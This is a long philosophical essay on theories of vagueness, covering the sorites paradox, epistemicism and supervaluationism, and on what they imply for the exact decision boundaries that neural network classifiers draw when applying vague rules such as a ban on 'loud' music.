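# Theories of vagueness and the sharp decision boundaries of neural networks

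## Vague rules and the exact lines that neural networks draw

A vague predicate is a word, such as "loud", "tall" or "toxic", that has borderline cases, where it neither plainly applies nor plainly fails to apply. Philosophers have argued about such words since antiquity, mostly because their ordinary use seems to lead to a paradox, the sorites. The argument now matters in practice because people give rules that contain vague words to neural networks, programs that learn from examples to sort inputs into classes. A network that sorts sounds into loud and not loud puts an exact line between them, though the word "loud" seems to supply no such line. Theories of vagueness disagree about whether one exists anyway, whether many lines would do equally well, or whether loudness only comes in degrees.

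Drafters often choose vague words on purpose. Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* that vague wording lets a law adapt to technologies its drafters did not foresee, and lets politicians who agree on a goal postpone arguments over the details. But citizens may be unable to tell what a vague law forbids, and officials can enforce it selectively, which is why American courts may strike down a criminal statute as "void for vagueness". Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026), in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, collect cases in which language models now apply vague terms. Platforms use them to identify "hate speech", AI companies train them on written principles full of words like "biased", and in 2023 an Iowa school district had ChatGPT screen its library catalogue for books that depict "sex acts".

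Suppose a simpler rule forbids loud music, and only the sound level matters. Music up to 60 decibels is clearly not loud, music from 80 decibels up is clearly loud, and everything in between is borderline. An engineer trains a network on recordings that people have labelled. The trained network flags every recording at 71.3 decibels or more and passes the rest, although nobody chose that threshold.

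Noise cameras in Newport, Rhode Island, capture the licence plates of vehicles that exceed a set decibel level, and the drivers get fines in the mail, according to Boston 25 News' *Boston's considering noise cameras* (2026). New York's cameras start recording above 85 decibels, as Straight Arrow News' *Did you know NYC has noise cameras that can lead to fines?* reports. In both cities someone chose the number, and the cameras use it in place of the vague word. In the example, by contrast, the rule still contains only the word, and the number came from training.

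The example simplifies in two ways. Real rules have many dimensions, so whether music is too loud may depend on the bass, the hour and how long it goes on. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes that vagueness then also affects which features count and how to weigh them against each other. Real borderline cases also don't start and stop at exact figures like 60 and 80. Twilight lies between day and night, but nobody can say exactly when twilight begins either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* uses this point to introduce higher-order vagueness, the lack of a clear edge between clear and borderline cases.

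### The sorites argument

Tradition credits the paradox to Eubulides, a Greek philosopher of the fourth century BC, and its name comes from the Greek for "heap". His grains of wheat can just as well be tenths of a decibel:

- Music at 60.0 decibels is not loud.
- If music at 60.0 decibels is not loud, then music at 60.1 decibels is not loud.
- If music at 60.1 decibels is not loud, then music at 60.2 decibels is not loud.
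- And so on, up to: if music at 79.9 decibels is not loud, then music at 80.0 decibels is not loud.
- Therefore music at 80.0 decibels is not loud.

The argument has one starting premise and 200 conditionals, and its only rule of inference is modus ponens (from "P" and "if P then Q", infer "Q"), applied 200 times. The starting premise describes a clear case, but the conclusion contradicts another clear case. The same reasoning, run downwards from 80 decibels, implies that music at 60 decibels is loud.

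The conditionals are attractive because of tolerance, the principle that a tiny change never affects whether a predicate applies. Hardly anyone can hear a difference of a tenth of a decibel, so it seems absurd that such a difference should turn permitted music into forbidden music. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997) gives three conditions for such an argument: an ordered series of values on the relevant dimension, neighbours that differ only slightly, and a predicate that is true of the first value and false of the last. Here the predicate is "not loud", but almost any vague word with a measurable dimension would work.

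Denying tolerance is also difficult, because it implies a sharp line that almost nobody believes in. If music at 60.0 decibels is not loud and music at 80.0 decibels is, then some value in the series is the first that is loud, by the principle that any non-empty set of whole numbers has a smallest member. That value would be the cut-off, meaning the exact point, if there is one, at which the rule itself starts or stops applying. This argument uses only ordinary logic and two premises that nobody doubts. Some philosophers have replied that logic does not apply to vague words at all. Others reject one of the premises or deny that the argument is valid, and a few have accepted the paradox and concluded that vague words are incoherent.

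### Ambiguity and ordinary ignorance

Vagueness is different from ambiguity, though the two are easy to confuse. An ambiguous word has several distinct meanings, as "loud" can describe a noisy sound or a garish shirt. A speaker can resolve the ambiguity by saying which meaning she intends, but this doesn't settle borderline cases. Even when "loud" clearly refers to sound, it is just as doubtful whether 70 decibels is loud. Many words are both ambiguous and vague. Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour give the example of "harmful", which can mean physical, emotional or reputational harm, and which stays vague even after one of these is chosen. The terms are used inconsistently in the literature. Dong and colleagues use "ambiguity" for both, and the cognitive science encyclopedia treats vagueness as a special kind of ambiguity in which the possible meanings differ only slightly, like "taller than 185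 cm" and "taller than 186 cm".

Ordinary ignorance of the facts is different again. Someone without a sound meter may not know whether the party next door breaks the rule, because she does not know how many decibels it produces. A meter cures that. Suppose now that the meter reads exactly 70.0 and that she knows everything else about the acoustics. She still cannot say whether the music is loud, and no further measurement looks likely to help. The Stanford entry on vagueness separates the two by calling a case relative if some better method of inquiry would settle it, and absolute if none would. Only the absolute cases matter for the theory of vagueness. (Epistemicists hold that even these involve a kind of ignorance, but about where the word's line lies and not about the sound.)

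### From input to verdict

A network takes in a list of numbers, which for a recording might be air pressures measured tens of thousands of times per second. Layers of simple arithmetic, using weights set during training, turn the list into a raw score for each class. A standard formula turns the scores into probabilities, and a threshold then turns a class's probability into a verdict.

For the noise network, suppose that the score for "loud" depends on the level $x$ in decibels like this:

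$$s(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(x-71.3)/2}}$$

The curve is S-shaped, with scores of about 0.004 at 60 decibels, exactly 0.5 at 71.3 and about 0.987 at 80. If the engineer sets the threshold at 0.5, the network flags music from 71.3 decibels up. If she sets it at 0.9, the same trained network flags music only from about 75.7 up. The line therefore depends on both the training and her choice of threshold. Google's *Thresholds and the confusion matrix*, a page of its machine learning course, advises against 0.5 when one kind of mistake does more harm than the other, as when losing a legitimate email is worse than letting spam through. It also warns against treating the score as the truth about the case. The software library Keras gives the negative verdict when score and threshold are equal, so with a threshold of 0.5 it would not flag a recording at exactly 71.3 decibels, whereas the network in the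 example does.

The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the verdict changes. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues, 2026) defines the boundary between two classes as the inputs that receive equal scores for both. *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks* (2026) defines it by the verdicts, as the points where an arbitrarily small change of input can switch the label. With a threshold of 0.5, both definitions put the noise network's boundary at 71.3. With a threshold of 0.9, only the definition by verdicts puts it at 75.7, where the verdict then changes, so that definition is better here.

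The boundary is a point when inputs vary along a single scale, but for a real recording or photograph it is a curved surface in a space with thousands of dimensions and cannot be inspected by eye. Paiton and colleagues measured the boundary around 100 test images. They found it close to the images in dozens of mutually perpendicular directions, and its distance grew only slowly as they added more directions.

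Even a better network must draw a line if it is deterministic, that is, if it always gives the same input the same verdict. We can prove this by running the sorites backwards. The network passes 60.0 and flags 80.0. If it gave both levels in every neighbouring pair the same verdict, it would give all 201 levels the same verdict, so at least one pair must get different verdicts. In the example, that pair is 71.2 and 71.3, and the conditional that fails is the 113th.

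Dzhafarov and Dzhafarov (2015), in *Classificatory Sorites, Probabilistic Supervenience, and Rule-Making*, prove that three assumptions cannot all hold of any system that responds to inputs: that the input fixes the response, that the response never varies among sufficiently similar inputs, and that a chain of similar inputs links two inputs with different responses. The first two can both hold for a jukebox with only two volume settings, at 55 and 85 decibels, because no chain of similar volumes links the settings. They cannot both hold for sound in general, because the volumes in between form such a chain.

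The two authors add that such a line is easy to find. They imagine a man called Max who consistently sorts the numbers from 0 to 1 into "close to 1" and "not close to 1", and never calls a number close after rejecting a larger one. Anyone allowed to question him can close in on his boundary by repeatedly halving the interval that contains it. The same method works for the noise network. Testing 70 decibels, then 75, then 72.5, and so on, shrinks the interval from 20 decibels to less than a tenth of a decibel in eight trials. The method relies on the verdicts changing only once. If they switch back and forth, it finds one boundary and misses the rest.

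The network's exact line does not show that "loud" has a cut-off. Dzhafarov and Dzhafarov distinguish the property that a responder ascribes, which may be arbitrarily vague, from the fact that the responder ascribes it, which is definite. "Flagged by the network" is an exact predicate, and the difficulty is determining whether it matches the vague predicate in the rule.

A model must also choose an exact value when it acts on a vague word instead of classifying with it. Tabach (2026), in *Does Slightly Mean Somewhat?*, told Anthropic's small model Claude Haiku 4.5 that architects should spend more time on innovation, using ten different words such as "slightly" and "drastically" to say how much more, and recorded the share of time that the model set. With sampling randomness turned off, the ten words produced only five different median values. "Slightly", "marginally", "somewhat" and "mildly"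 each produced 50 per cent in all thirty of their runs.

### Graded policies

The simplest way for a designer to soften the jump at 71.3 decibels is to report the score and leave the verdict to someone else. Sounds at 71.2 and 71.3 decibels then get scores of 0.488 and 0.5 rather than opposite verdicts, though each sound still gets an exact number.

Another way is to add milder responses. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI did this for its chatbots. Earlier models had learned to either comply with a request or refuse it. GPT-5 learned to choose among a full answer, a restricted answer that stays general, and a refusal that points to alternatives. During training, each response to a safety-related request received a safety score between 0 and 1, with intermediate values for borderline violations, and this was multiplied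 by a helpfulness score. When the researchers evaluated the finished models, however, they used only two labels, so graders had to call every borderline response either safe or unsafe. A noise rule with a warning between "pass" and "flag" would have the same structure as GPT-5's three options, with two lines instead of one and a smaller change in response at each.

A designer can also have the network answer at random, with a probability that depends on the input. Dzhafarov and Dzhafarov give Max a counterpart, Zora, whose answer to a given number varies from one occasion to the next but has a fixed probability. Her probability of saying "close to 1" climbs from 0 to 1, so no single point separates the numbers she calls close to 1 from the rest. The probability must still change somewhere, so tolerance fails for the probabilities too, though only by tiny amounts. If the noise network flagged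 music with probability $s(x)$, it would flag about one recording in 285 at 60 decibels, which is clearly not loud, and pass about one in 78 at 80 decibels, which is clearly loud. To get every clear case right, a random policy must flag clearly loud recordings with probability exactly 1 and recordings that are clearly not loud with probability exactly 0.

Some models behave like Zora though no one planned it. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, tested four small open models on 876 harmful requests under twenty randomness settings. Depending on the model, the response to between 18 and 28 per cent of the requests changed between refusal, partial help and full compliance as the settings changed. Responses varied most for requests for copyrighted text and hardly at all for requests about self-harm. Even with sampling randomness turned off, 5 to 12 per cent changed category, which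 Larsen attributes to rounding in the hardware and noise in the model that judged the responses. The requests a model treats inconsistently need not be the ones for which the rule is vague.

### Three senses of compliance

Whether a deterministic network complies with a vague rule depends on what compliance demands, and there are at least three candidates.

Clear-case compliance requires only that the network give the right verdict on every clear case. The noise network must pass everything up to 60 decibels and flag everything from 80 decibels up, but it may do anything between those levels.

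A network meets the stricter standard of admissible-line compliance if its verdicts, taken together, match a single precisification of the vague predicate. A precisification makes the predicate exact while respecting its clear cases and its logical connections. For "loud", it sets a threshold $t$ in the admissible range, above 60 and no higher than 80, such that music is loud if and only if it reaches $t$ decibels.

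A network complies exactly with a rule only if its verdict matches the rule's application in every case. If "loud" has a cut-off at 68.4, the network must flag music from 68.4 up, and a network that draws its line at 71.3 wrongly passes everything from 68.4 to just under 71.3. If "loud" has no cut-off, and the rule neither applies nor fails to apply to some music, a network with only two verdicts cannot comply exactly.

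Suppose a network passes every sound up to 60 and flags every sound from 80 up, but in between it flags 65, passes 70 and flags 75. It has clear-case compliance, and each of the three middle verdicts is defensible on its own, since a line at 62 would flag 65, and a line at 72 would pass 70 and flag 75. But no single line gives all three verdicts, because any line low enough to flag 65 also flags 70. The network fails admissible-line compliance because it counts a quieter sound as loud and a louder one as not loud, which no way of making "loud" exact allows.

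The network with its line at 71.3 decibels has clear-case compliance and admissible-line compliance, but that may not be enough for it to comply with the rule. If "loud" has an exact boundary at some other point that nobody has located, the network is wrong about every recording between that point and its own line. Eight trials find the network's line to within a tenth of a decibel, but no similar procedure is known for the word "loud". Formal verification, a mathematical proof that a network has a stated property on all inputs of a stated kind, cannot begin until someone has stated the property.

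## The epistemicist view that a rule has one correct but unknown cut-off

Epistemicists think that "loud" has an exact cut-off that nobody can discover. Music at some level is loud, and music a tenth of a decibel quieter is not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the idea back to Chrysippus, a Stoic of the third century BC. Its best-known modern defenders are Roy Sorensen and Timothy Williamson, author of *Vagueness* (1994). People hesitate over whether music at 70 decibels is loud, or disagree about it, or agree that any firm verdict would be out of place. According to epistemicists, as their critic Wright (1995) summarizes the view in *The Epistemic Conception of Vagueness*, speakers react in these ways because they do not know where the boundary lies, rather than because the word has no definite application at that level.

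Even its defenders admit that this is hard to believe. They accept it mainly because of what they would have to give up otherwise.

### The argument from classical logic

Epistemicists accept that some level in the series is the first loud one, as ordinary logic implies. On their view, one of the 200 conditionals in the sorites is false, so the argument is unsound and nothing else has to change. Sorensen has complained that fewer than one expert in ten accepts this reasoning, although he considers it simple and sound.

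Williamson argues against the view that at 70 decibels the sentence "this music is loud" is neither true nor false. His argument uses two principles, which *Williamson on Epistemicism* (Dorr, 2005) sets out. If a statement says that P, then it is true if and only if P, and it is false if and only if not P. Suppose Anna says "this music is loud" and her statement is neither true nor false. Since it is not true, the music is not loud. Since it is not false, it is not the case that the music is not loud. These contradict each other, so her statement must be true or false. To avoid this conclusion, an opponent has to reject one of the principles or give "not" a weaker meaning, and philosophers have tried both.

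Dorr thinks the argument for ignorance does not need the notion of truth. Either the music is loud or it is not. Nobody knows that it is loud, and nobody knows that it is not, so there is something about the music that nobody knows. The first premise is an instance of the law of excluded middle, which several rival theories also accept.

Another argument for a cut-off involves a row of cooperative, omniscient people who hear music at 70 decibels and are each asked to say "yes" if and only if it is loud. If they all do as asked, they either all say "yes" or all stay silent, because they are judging the same music. If this is repeated at every volume, they all switch at the same point, which looks like a cut-off. Dorr replies that at a borderline volume it may be indeterminate whether a person who says "yes" has followed the instruction, so there is no reason to expect the answers to match.

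This reply rests on a doubt about whether ignorance is involved at all. Dorr (2003), in *Vagueness Without Ignorance*, considers a glass that is two-thirds full. We don't want to say either that it is "pretty full" or that it isn't. We are also reluctant to say whether there is intelligent life elsewhere in our galaxy, but that is because we lack facts. Someone who knew all the relevant facts about the glass would still not want to answer. An epistemicist will say that this person does not know all the relevant facts, since she does not know where "pretty full" begins. That assumes the cut-off exists, but Dorr's description of her assumes that it doesn't, so the example mostly shows that the two sides start from very different assumptions.

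The case for epistemicism therefore rests largely on comparison with rival theories. Williamson (1997), in *Précis of "Vagueness"*, stresses that it keeps classical logic and the two principles about truth, which have a long record of success and fit well with established theories in other fields. MacFarlane (2019), in *How to Resist Epistemicism*, adds that nonclassical theories share its strangest feature, boundaries that nobody can know. If borderline music has a third status between loud and not loud, for example, that status begins and ends at lines nobody can find. MacFarlane still thinks that one can resist epistemicism, but only with both an argument that words cannot impose unknowable boundaries and a theory of meaning that does without them.

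### How use could fix an exact line

It is hard to see what could put the line for "loud" at 68.2 decibels rather than 68.3. Nature may help settle what counts as gold, but there is no obvious natural boundary for loudness. Williamson answers that the overall use of the word fixes the line, so "loud" could not differ in meaning unless people used it, or were disposed to use it, differently. He offers no formula for deriving meaning from use, and holds that the dependence may be "unsurveyably chaotic" (quoted in Kerr and Scharp 2022, *The End of Vagueness*). He also points out that nobody else has such a formula, so it would be unfair to demand one only from epistemicists.

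Suppose people are exactly as ready to call music at some volume loud as to call it not loud. Epistemicists must still say that one of the two descriptions is true. Williamson replies that falsity is the default, because a statement is false whenever it fails to be true. A perfect tie does not make "this music is loud" true, so the music is not loud. Dorr doubts that this kind of default can break every tie. Speakers might be related in exactly the same way to two candidate referents of the name "Kilimanjaro", neither of which is the default.

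Kerr and Scharp read Williamson more broadly, as holding that every case left unsettled by use counts as false. For "loud", that would put the cut-off at the top of the borderline range, near 80 decibels, and a network that flags music from 71.3 decibels up would be far too strict. But Williamson needs this default only for exact ties, and on that narrower reading the cut-off could be lower.

Williamson holds that people can understand the word "loud" without being able to say where it begins to apply, because he takes understanding a word to be full participation in the practice of using it. Someone who applies "loud" as other competent speakers do knows what it means, even if she has no idea whether it applies at 70 decibels.

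### The margin for error

Williamson explains why nobody can find the cut-off by starting from ordinary inexact knowledge. Suppose a man without a meter judges by ear that the music next door is at 70 decibels or more, and it happens to be at exactly 70.0. He is right, but only by luck, because he would have judged the same at 69.9, so he doesn't know that the music is that loud. Knowledge requires a margin for error, which means that his judgement must also be true in the cases too close to the actual one for him to tell apart.

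Let $L(x)$ mean that music at $x$ decibels is loud, let $K$ mean "someone knows that", and let $m$ be a small margin. The principle then has one form for "loud" and another for "not loud":

$$K\,L(x)\rightarrow L(x-m) \qquad\qquad K\,\neg L(x)\rightarrow \neg L(x+m)$$

Suppose that the cut-off is at 68.2 decibels and the margin is 0.1 decibels. If someone knew that music at 68.2 is loud, music at 68.1 would be loud too. It isn't, so nobody knows that music at 68.2 is loud. By the same reasoning, nobody knows that music at 68.1 is not loud. Knowing that the cut-off is at 68.2 requires knowing both facts, so nobody can know it. In general, if the cut-off is $c$ and the margin is $m$, nobody can know that music is loud unless its level is at least $c+m$, or that it is not loud unless its level is below $c-m$.

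A margin of 2 decibels would rule out knowledge from 66.2 to just under 70.2. To cover the whole borderline range of the example, the margin would have to be about 8 decibels below the cut-off and 12 above it. If the two margins were equal, anyone who knew the ends of the range could find the cut-off by taking the midpoint, so epistemicists have to say that nobody can do this. Their reason is that the principle also applies to knowledge about knowledge. With a cut-off at 68.2 decibels and a margin of 2, someone can know that music is loud only from 70.2 up, and can know that she knows it only from 72.2 up. The ends of the range are therefore as hard to know as the cut-off. Williamson's explanation thus predicts higher-order vagueness, which he counts in its favour.

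The margin principle resembles tolerance, which produced the paradox, but does not produce one itself. Tolerance leads from "music at 80.0 is loud" to "music at 79.9 is loud", which is the premise for the next step. The margin principle requires the stronger premise that someone *knows* that music at 80.0 is loud, and yields only that music at 79.9 is loud. The next step requires that someone also know this, which does not follow from the principle. People do in fact know it, so the chain can continue for a while, but it stops where their knowledge stops, which is above the cut-off.

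According to the KK principle, anyone who knows something also knows that they know it. If this were true, the paradox would return. Someone who knew that music at 80.0 is loud would know that she knew it. If she also knew the margin principle, she could infer, and so know, that music at 79.9 is loud. By repeating these steps, she could come to know that music at 60 is loud. Williamson therefore needs the KK principle to be false. *Williamson on vagueness, the margin of error principle, and the KK principle* (2023) discusses his attempts to refute it and difficulties for his approach.

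Dorr identifies a gap in this explanation. The man's guess was lucky because the music next door could easily have been slightly quieter. But if 100 grains can make a heap, they could not have failed to. Similarly, if music at 68.2 decibels is loud, there is no nearby situation in which music at that level isn't (holding fixed the place, the hour and so on). Williamson's solution is that the word could easily have had a slightly different meaning. In *Reply to Yli-Vakkuri*, he points out that "Jack is bald" can go from true to false because Jack has more hair, or because people use "bald" a little more strictly. Had people used "loud" a little more strictly, the cut-off might have been at 68.4, and nobody would have noticed. A woman who accepts the sentence "music at 68.2 decibels is loud" would still have accepted it when it was false, so although she is in fact right, she is right only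 by luck.

Even some people who grant that cut-offs exist criticise this explanation. Magidor and Kearns (2008), in *Epistemicism about vagueness and meta-linguistic safety*, assume for most of the paper that Williamson is right about cut-offs, but argue that the risk of error across nearby meanings does not explain why we cannot know them. Mahtani (2008), in *Williamson on inexact knowledge*, argues that margin-for-error principles fail for inexact knowledge where the relevant quantity has the same value in all close cases. Williamson (2007), in *Knowledge within the margin for error*, criticises Sorensen's alternative explanation, on which nothing in the world makes a borderline truth true. So someone can believe that "loud" has a cut-off and still hope that a better method will find it.

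### The network at 71.3 decibels

If the rule's cut-off is 68.2 decibels, the noise network does not comply with it exactly, because it is wrong across a band of 3.1 decibels. For example, it permits music at 70 decibels, which the rule forbids.

No human check would reveal the mistake. Suppose the engineer plays the recording at 70 decibels to a panel. Members who agree with the network are wrong and the rest are right only by luck, but she cannot tell which group is right, even with a larger panel. If the cut-off falls on a tenth of a decibel, there are 200 places it could be, so a line she placed at random would have a 1 in 200 chance of matching it. She could not find out whether it did. At most, she could keep her expected error down, for instance by avoiding the ends of the range.

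### Kerr and Scharp on whether AI could find the cut-off

Kerr and Scharp are not epistemicists, but they think that if there are cut-offs, AI may be able to find them. Williamson leaves open that a being with powers beyond our imagination might know a cut-off. Kerr and Scharp therefore take "cannot know" to mean that human beings cannot know the cut-offs with the technology they have, which changes over time.

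They find four grounds for this ignorance in Williamson's book. Nobody can survey how all speakers use a word. Speakers could easily have used it slightly differently, and the cut-off would then have been different too. Even someone who had surveyed every use would not know how use determines meaning. Finally, speakers sometimes use the word mistakenly, and there is no good way to filter out these mistakes. People misjudge how thin someone is, or how thin other people usually are, and these errors may be systematic.

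Kerr and Scharp answer the point about surveying use by noting that companies such as Google and Facebook collect vast records of what people write, say and do, and have algorithms to process them. Their other replies rely on linguistics. They argue that linguists who study meaning test their theories against a fairly narrow set of judgements, mostly about which sentences entail, contradict or mean the same as others. English speakers agree, for example, that if Heather broke the window, then the window broke. If such judgements fix meaning, a few different verdicts about particular sounds would not change the meaning of "loud". The cut-off could not then easily have been elsewhere, so the margin for error would not prevent us from knowing it. Mistakes would not affect meaning either, since someone who mistakes a window for a door still accepts the right entailments. Kerr and Scharp add that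 linguists' theories, and the evidence used to test them, already show how use determines meaning.

They then imagine an app called the "Ultimate Dictionary". A user points her phone at a wall and asks whether it is mauve, and the app answers that it is lavender, taking into account the lighting and the conversation she is having. The app might work by processing language, by classifying examples, or by building theories of meaning from linguistic data, much as some programs already infer equations of motion from data about moving objects.

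Kerr and Scharp's other example is plant classification. Botanists labelled the plants of an arboretum in China, and classifiers trained on datasets like theirs now outperform many experts. Suppose experts know a plant's genetics and biochemistry, but nobody can classify it. It is an orchid because of ungathered facts about how people use the word. A classifier trained on experts' verdicts then predicts that it is an orchid. Kerr and Scharp conclude that people now know what the plant is and that "orchid" has become less vague. If experts had known all about the use of the word and lacked only a genetic test, they would have learned about the plant from the test, but the word would have stayed just as vague.

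They call the resulting position technological epistemicism. On this view, vague words have sharp boundaries and vagueness is ignorance of where those boundaries lie, but this ignorance shrinks as data and methods improve, and may eventually disappear. They do not claim to know that the view is true. They suspect that vagueness comes in several kinds, and that better data would remove only the kind that is ignorance.

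Kerr and Scharp's appeal to linguistics seems weakest when it comes to fixing an exact cut-off for the noise rule. Speakers agree that anything louder than loud music is loud, and that loud music is audible. These judgements fit a cut-off at 61 decibels as well as one at 79. Kerr and Scharp anticipate the objection that theories of meaning do not supply exact boundaries, and reply that such theories assign each word a determinate set of things it applies to. But a theory can define "loud" as applying to whatever exceeds a certain standard without specifying that the standard is 68.2 decibels.

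They also say that reducing the vagueness of a single word even slightly would refute epistemicism. I expect an epistemicist to reply that a case which better data can settle was never an absolute borderline case, and was more like the volume of the party next door before anyone measured it. The orchid fits that reply well, because nature largely determines what an orchid is, and later evidence could show that the classifier was right. It is hard to think of later evidence that could show a classifier was right about music at 70 decibels.

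### Labels and the cut-off

A classifier trained on human labels learns mainly how the labellers apply those labels. Suppose many people label recordings at each level as loud or not loud. The usual training method pushes the network's score at each level towards the share of people who chose "loud", so a threshold of 0.5 puts the line where they split evenly. If the noise network got its line this way, 71.3 is the level where the labellers split evenly. More labels would locate that level more precisely, but would not move it towards 68.2.

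Williamson denies that the majority line is the cut-off. In another passage that Kerr and Scharp quote, he writes that truth-conditions "cannot be reduced to the statistics of assent and dissent", and he rules out both majority and unanimous assent as the test. In the example, the network's score curve implies that only about 18 per cent of labellers would call music at 68.2 decibels loud. On Williamson's view, the other 82 per cent would be wrong, although they hear the music perfectly well. This may be harder to believe than the claim that a cut-off exists. An epistemicist can reply that a labelling task captures only a small part of how people use a word, and that an even split among labellers at 71.3 decibels is therefore not a tie in use as a whole. But then labels are poor evidence of where the cut-off is.

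Dorr asks whether people lack any method that would give them true beliefs about borderline cases and would not have given them false ones if the meaning had been slightly different. A trained network is an obvious candidate, because if people had used "loud" more strictly, the labels would have been stricter and the network's line would have moved. But suppose the cut-off is at 68.4 decibels and the line is at 71.5. Even if the line always moved by the same amount as the cut-off, it would still be 3.1 decibels too high. To correct it, the engineer would have to know the size of the gap, which would require knowing how use determines meaning. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the sorites, it is doubtful that anyone could recognise the right function from use to meaning, since the only apparent test is whether it yields the correct boundaries.

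The Ultimate Dictionary faces the same difficulty. Kerr and Scharp suggest that if people identify photos of cats correctly 90 per cent of the time and an algorithm manages 95, people can learn from the algorithm. But calculating those percentages requires knowing which photos contain cats, and nobody knows the correct answers for walls on the border between mauve and lavender. Good results on clear cases do not supply those answers, because networks with cut-offs at 62, 71.3 and 78 decibels would all get every clear case right but disagree with one another about most of the borderline range.

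In 2022 Kerr and Scharp thought such an app was likely in the near future. Multimodal models, which take images as well as text, can now answer a user who photographs a wall and asks whether it is mauve, so the prediction about technology has held up well. The further claim, that people would come to know the boundary of "mauve" this way, has gained much less support. A model could answer "lavender" just as fluently if the boundary were somewhere else. When two models disagree, or one model changes its answer between runs, nobody can tell which answer is right.

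Kerr and Scharp expect people to trust such answers only if the system can explain them. They imagine a button that runs SHAP, a method for estimating how much each feature of the input contributed to the output. For the noise network, SHAP would attribute the output entirely to the sound level. The engineer would then know why the network flagged a recording, but not whether 71.3 is the correct cut-off.

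### A categoriser that cannot find its own boundary

People might also fail to find a boundary because looking for it makes it move. Baumgaertner, in *Vagueness Intuitions and the Mobility of Cognitive Sortals*, models this with two simple systems that classify people as middle-aged. Each stores the ages 40, 47 and 50, and accepts any age from five years below the lowest to five years above the highest, so from 35 to 55. One system, Waste, discards each case after classifying it. The other, Recycle, adds each accepted case to its list. Once Recycle has accepted someone aged 53, its upper limit rises to 58. This lets Recycle adapt when the people it classifies change gradually, but each test can also move its boundary.

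Baumgaertner's Bounded Precision Theorem proves that if each update shifts the boundary by at least $j$, a search in steps of $k$ cannot locate it to within a single step when $j \geq k$. The proof uses a pair of neighbouring cases. Suppose a listener's boundary for "loud" is at 71.3 decibels and shifts by half a decibel whenever she judges a sound close to it. If she hears music at 71.3 and calls it loud, her boundary drops to 70.8, so she then calls music at 71.2 loud as well. If she hears 71.2 first and calls it not loud, her boundary rises to 71.8, so she calls 71.3 not loud too. Either way, she never finds two neighbouring levels that she judges differently. She can find them if the steps are larger than the shift, just as people can say where red stops in a row of eight crayons that runs from red to green.

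Baumgaertner argues that people plausibly work like this. He cites the philosopher Diana Raffman's suggestion that people judging a series of colour patches from red to orange switch at a different point if they go through it in the other direction. In Delia Graff Fara's version of epistemicism, as the Stanford Encyclopedia describes it, the boundary also moves, but it moves with the speaker's interests, so it is never where the speaker is looking.

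A network whose weights stay fixed after training is like Waste, which is why repeated halving can locate the noise network's line. A network that kept training on its own outputs could behave like Recycle. Even then, an engineer could keep the boundary in place by saving a copy before each test and restoring it afterwards. People cannot copy themselves, but that is a practical obstacle, unlike the one Williamson describes. The model shows that failing to find a sharp boundary is weak evidence that there is none. Because it concerns one individual's dispositions, it leaves open whether the public word "loud" has a correct cut-off.

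### Revised forms of epistemicism

Watson (2026), in *Vagueness: Two Myths*, tries to keep the claim that every borderline statement is true or false while giving up sharp borders. He argues that our intuitions never supported strict tolerance, because nobody can imagine a sound growing louder by a millionth of a decibel. We imagine it growing a little louder, and we then believe a generalisation like "dogs bark", which allows exceptions and so cannot support a sorites argument. He proposes that the cases to which a vague word applies do not end at a single cut-off but are scattered irregularly across the borderline range, as one might expect if meaning depends on messy use.

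On Watson's model, music at 70.1 decibels could be loud, music at 70.2 not loud, and music at 70.3 loud again. Exact compliance would then require a network to flag some sounds and pass slightly louder ones, which admissible-line compliance forbids. The model also conflicts with what most speakers would surely say, that if one sound is loud, any louder sound is loud in the same circumstances. It does not remove abrupt changes between neighbouring levels either, because scattering the loud levels creates more of them.

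Mosdell (2015), in *When to think like an epistemicist*, defends the view in what he calls a backhanded way. He argues that its formal commitments come from good practical reasoning rather than metaphysical necessity, since anyone who uses classical logic to manage a vague situation needs practical principles to connect the logic with what it represents. On this argument, the engineer applying the noise rule would have a good reason to treat every recording as either loud or not loud, because someone has to decide whether to issue a fine. That reason would not support the claim that the line she chose is 3.1 decibels from the correct one.

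## The supervaluationist view that many cut-offs are admissible and none is the correct one

Supervaluationists agree with epistemicists that classical logic applies to vague words, but they deny that "loud" has a hidden cut-off that the network's line could miss by 3.1 decibels. On their view, speakers have settled that music at 60 decibels is not loud and that music at 80 decibels is, but have left the levels in between open. Many thresholds respect everything speakers have settled, and none is the correct one. A sentence about loudness is true if it holds on all of these thresholds.

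Bennett and Gomez Alvarez (2023), in *Vagueness in Predicates and Objects*, credit Mehlberg with an early proposal of this kind and van Fraassen with the formal method, which he developed for sentences that presuppose something. Fine (1975), in *Vagueness, Truth and Logic*, then used that method to build a theory of vagueness. He describes vagueness as a deficiency of meaning. His example is an invented word, "nice", which applies to numbers greater than 15, does not apply to numbers less than 13, and has no other rules. Nobody would expect research to reveal whether 14 is nice. Supervaluationists think the question of whether a 70-decibel sound is "loud" is similar, except that the rules for "loud" grew out of use.

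### Supertruth and penumbral connections

If sound levels are measured in tenths of a decibel, "loud" has 200 admissible precisifications in the example, with thresholds at 60.1, 60.2 and so on up to 80.0. A sentence is supertrue if it is true on all of them, superfalse if it is false on all of them, and otherwise neither. Fine identifies truth with supertruth and calls this a principle of non-pedantry, because a sentence counts as true when its truth does not depend on exactly what the speaker means.

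"Music at 85 decibels is loud" is therefore true. "Music at 70 decibels is loud" is neither true nor false, because it is true on the 100 thresholds up to 70.0 and false on the 100 above. But "music at 70 decibels is either loud or not loud" is true, because one half or the other is true on every threshold. All the theorems of classical logic remain true for the same reason.

Borderline statements also have logical relations to one another, which Fine calls penumbral connections. For example, the sentence "If music at 70 decibels is loud, so is music at 71" is true even though neither half is true on its own, because no threshold makes 70 loud and 71 not loud.

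Fine uses these connections to argue against theories that give borderline statements a third truth value. A blob might be on the border between pink and red and also be a borderline case of "small". "The blob is pink and red" is then false, whereas "the blob is pink and small" is unsettled. Yet both sentences join two unsettled halves, so a table that computes the value of an "and" sentence from the values of its halves can't give them different values. Supervaluationists can explain the difference because some precisifications make the blob both pink and small, but none makes it both pink and red.

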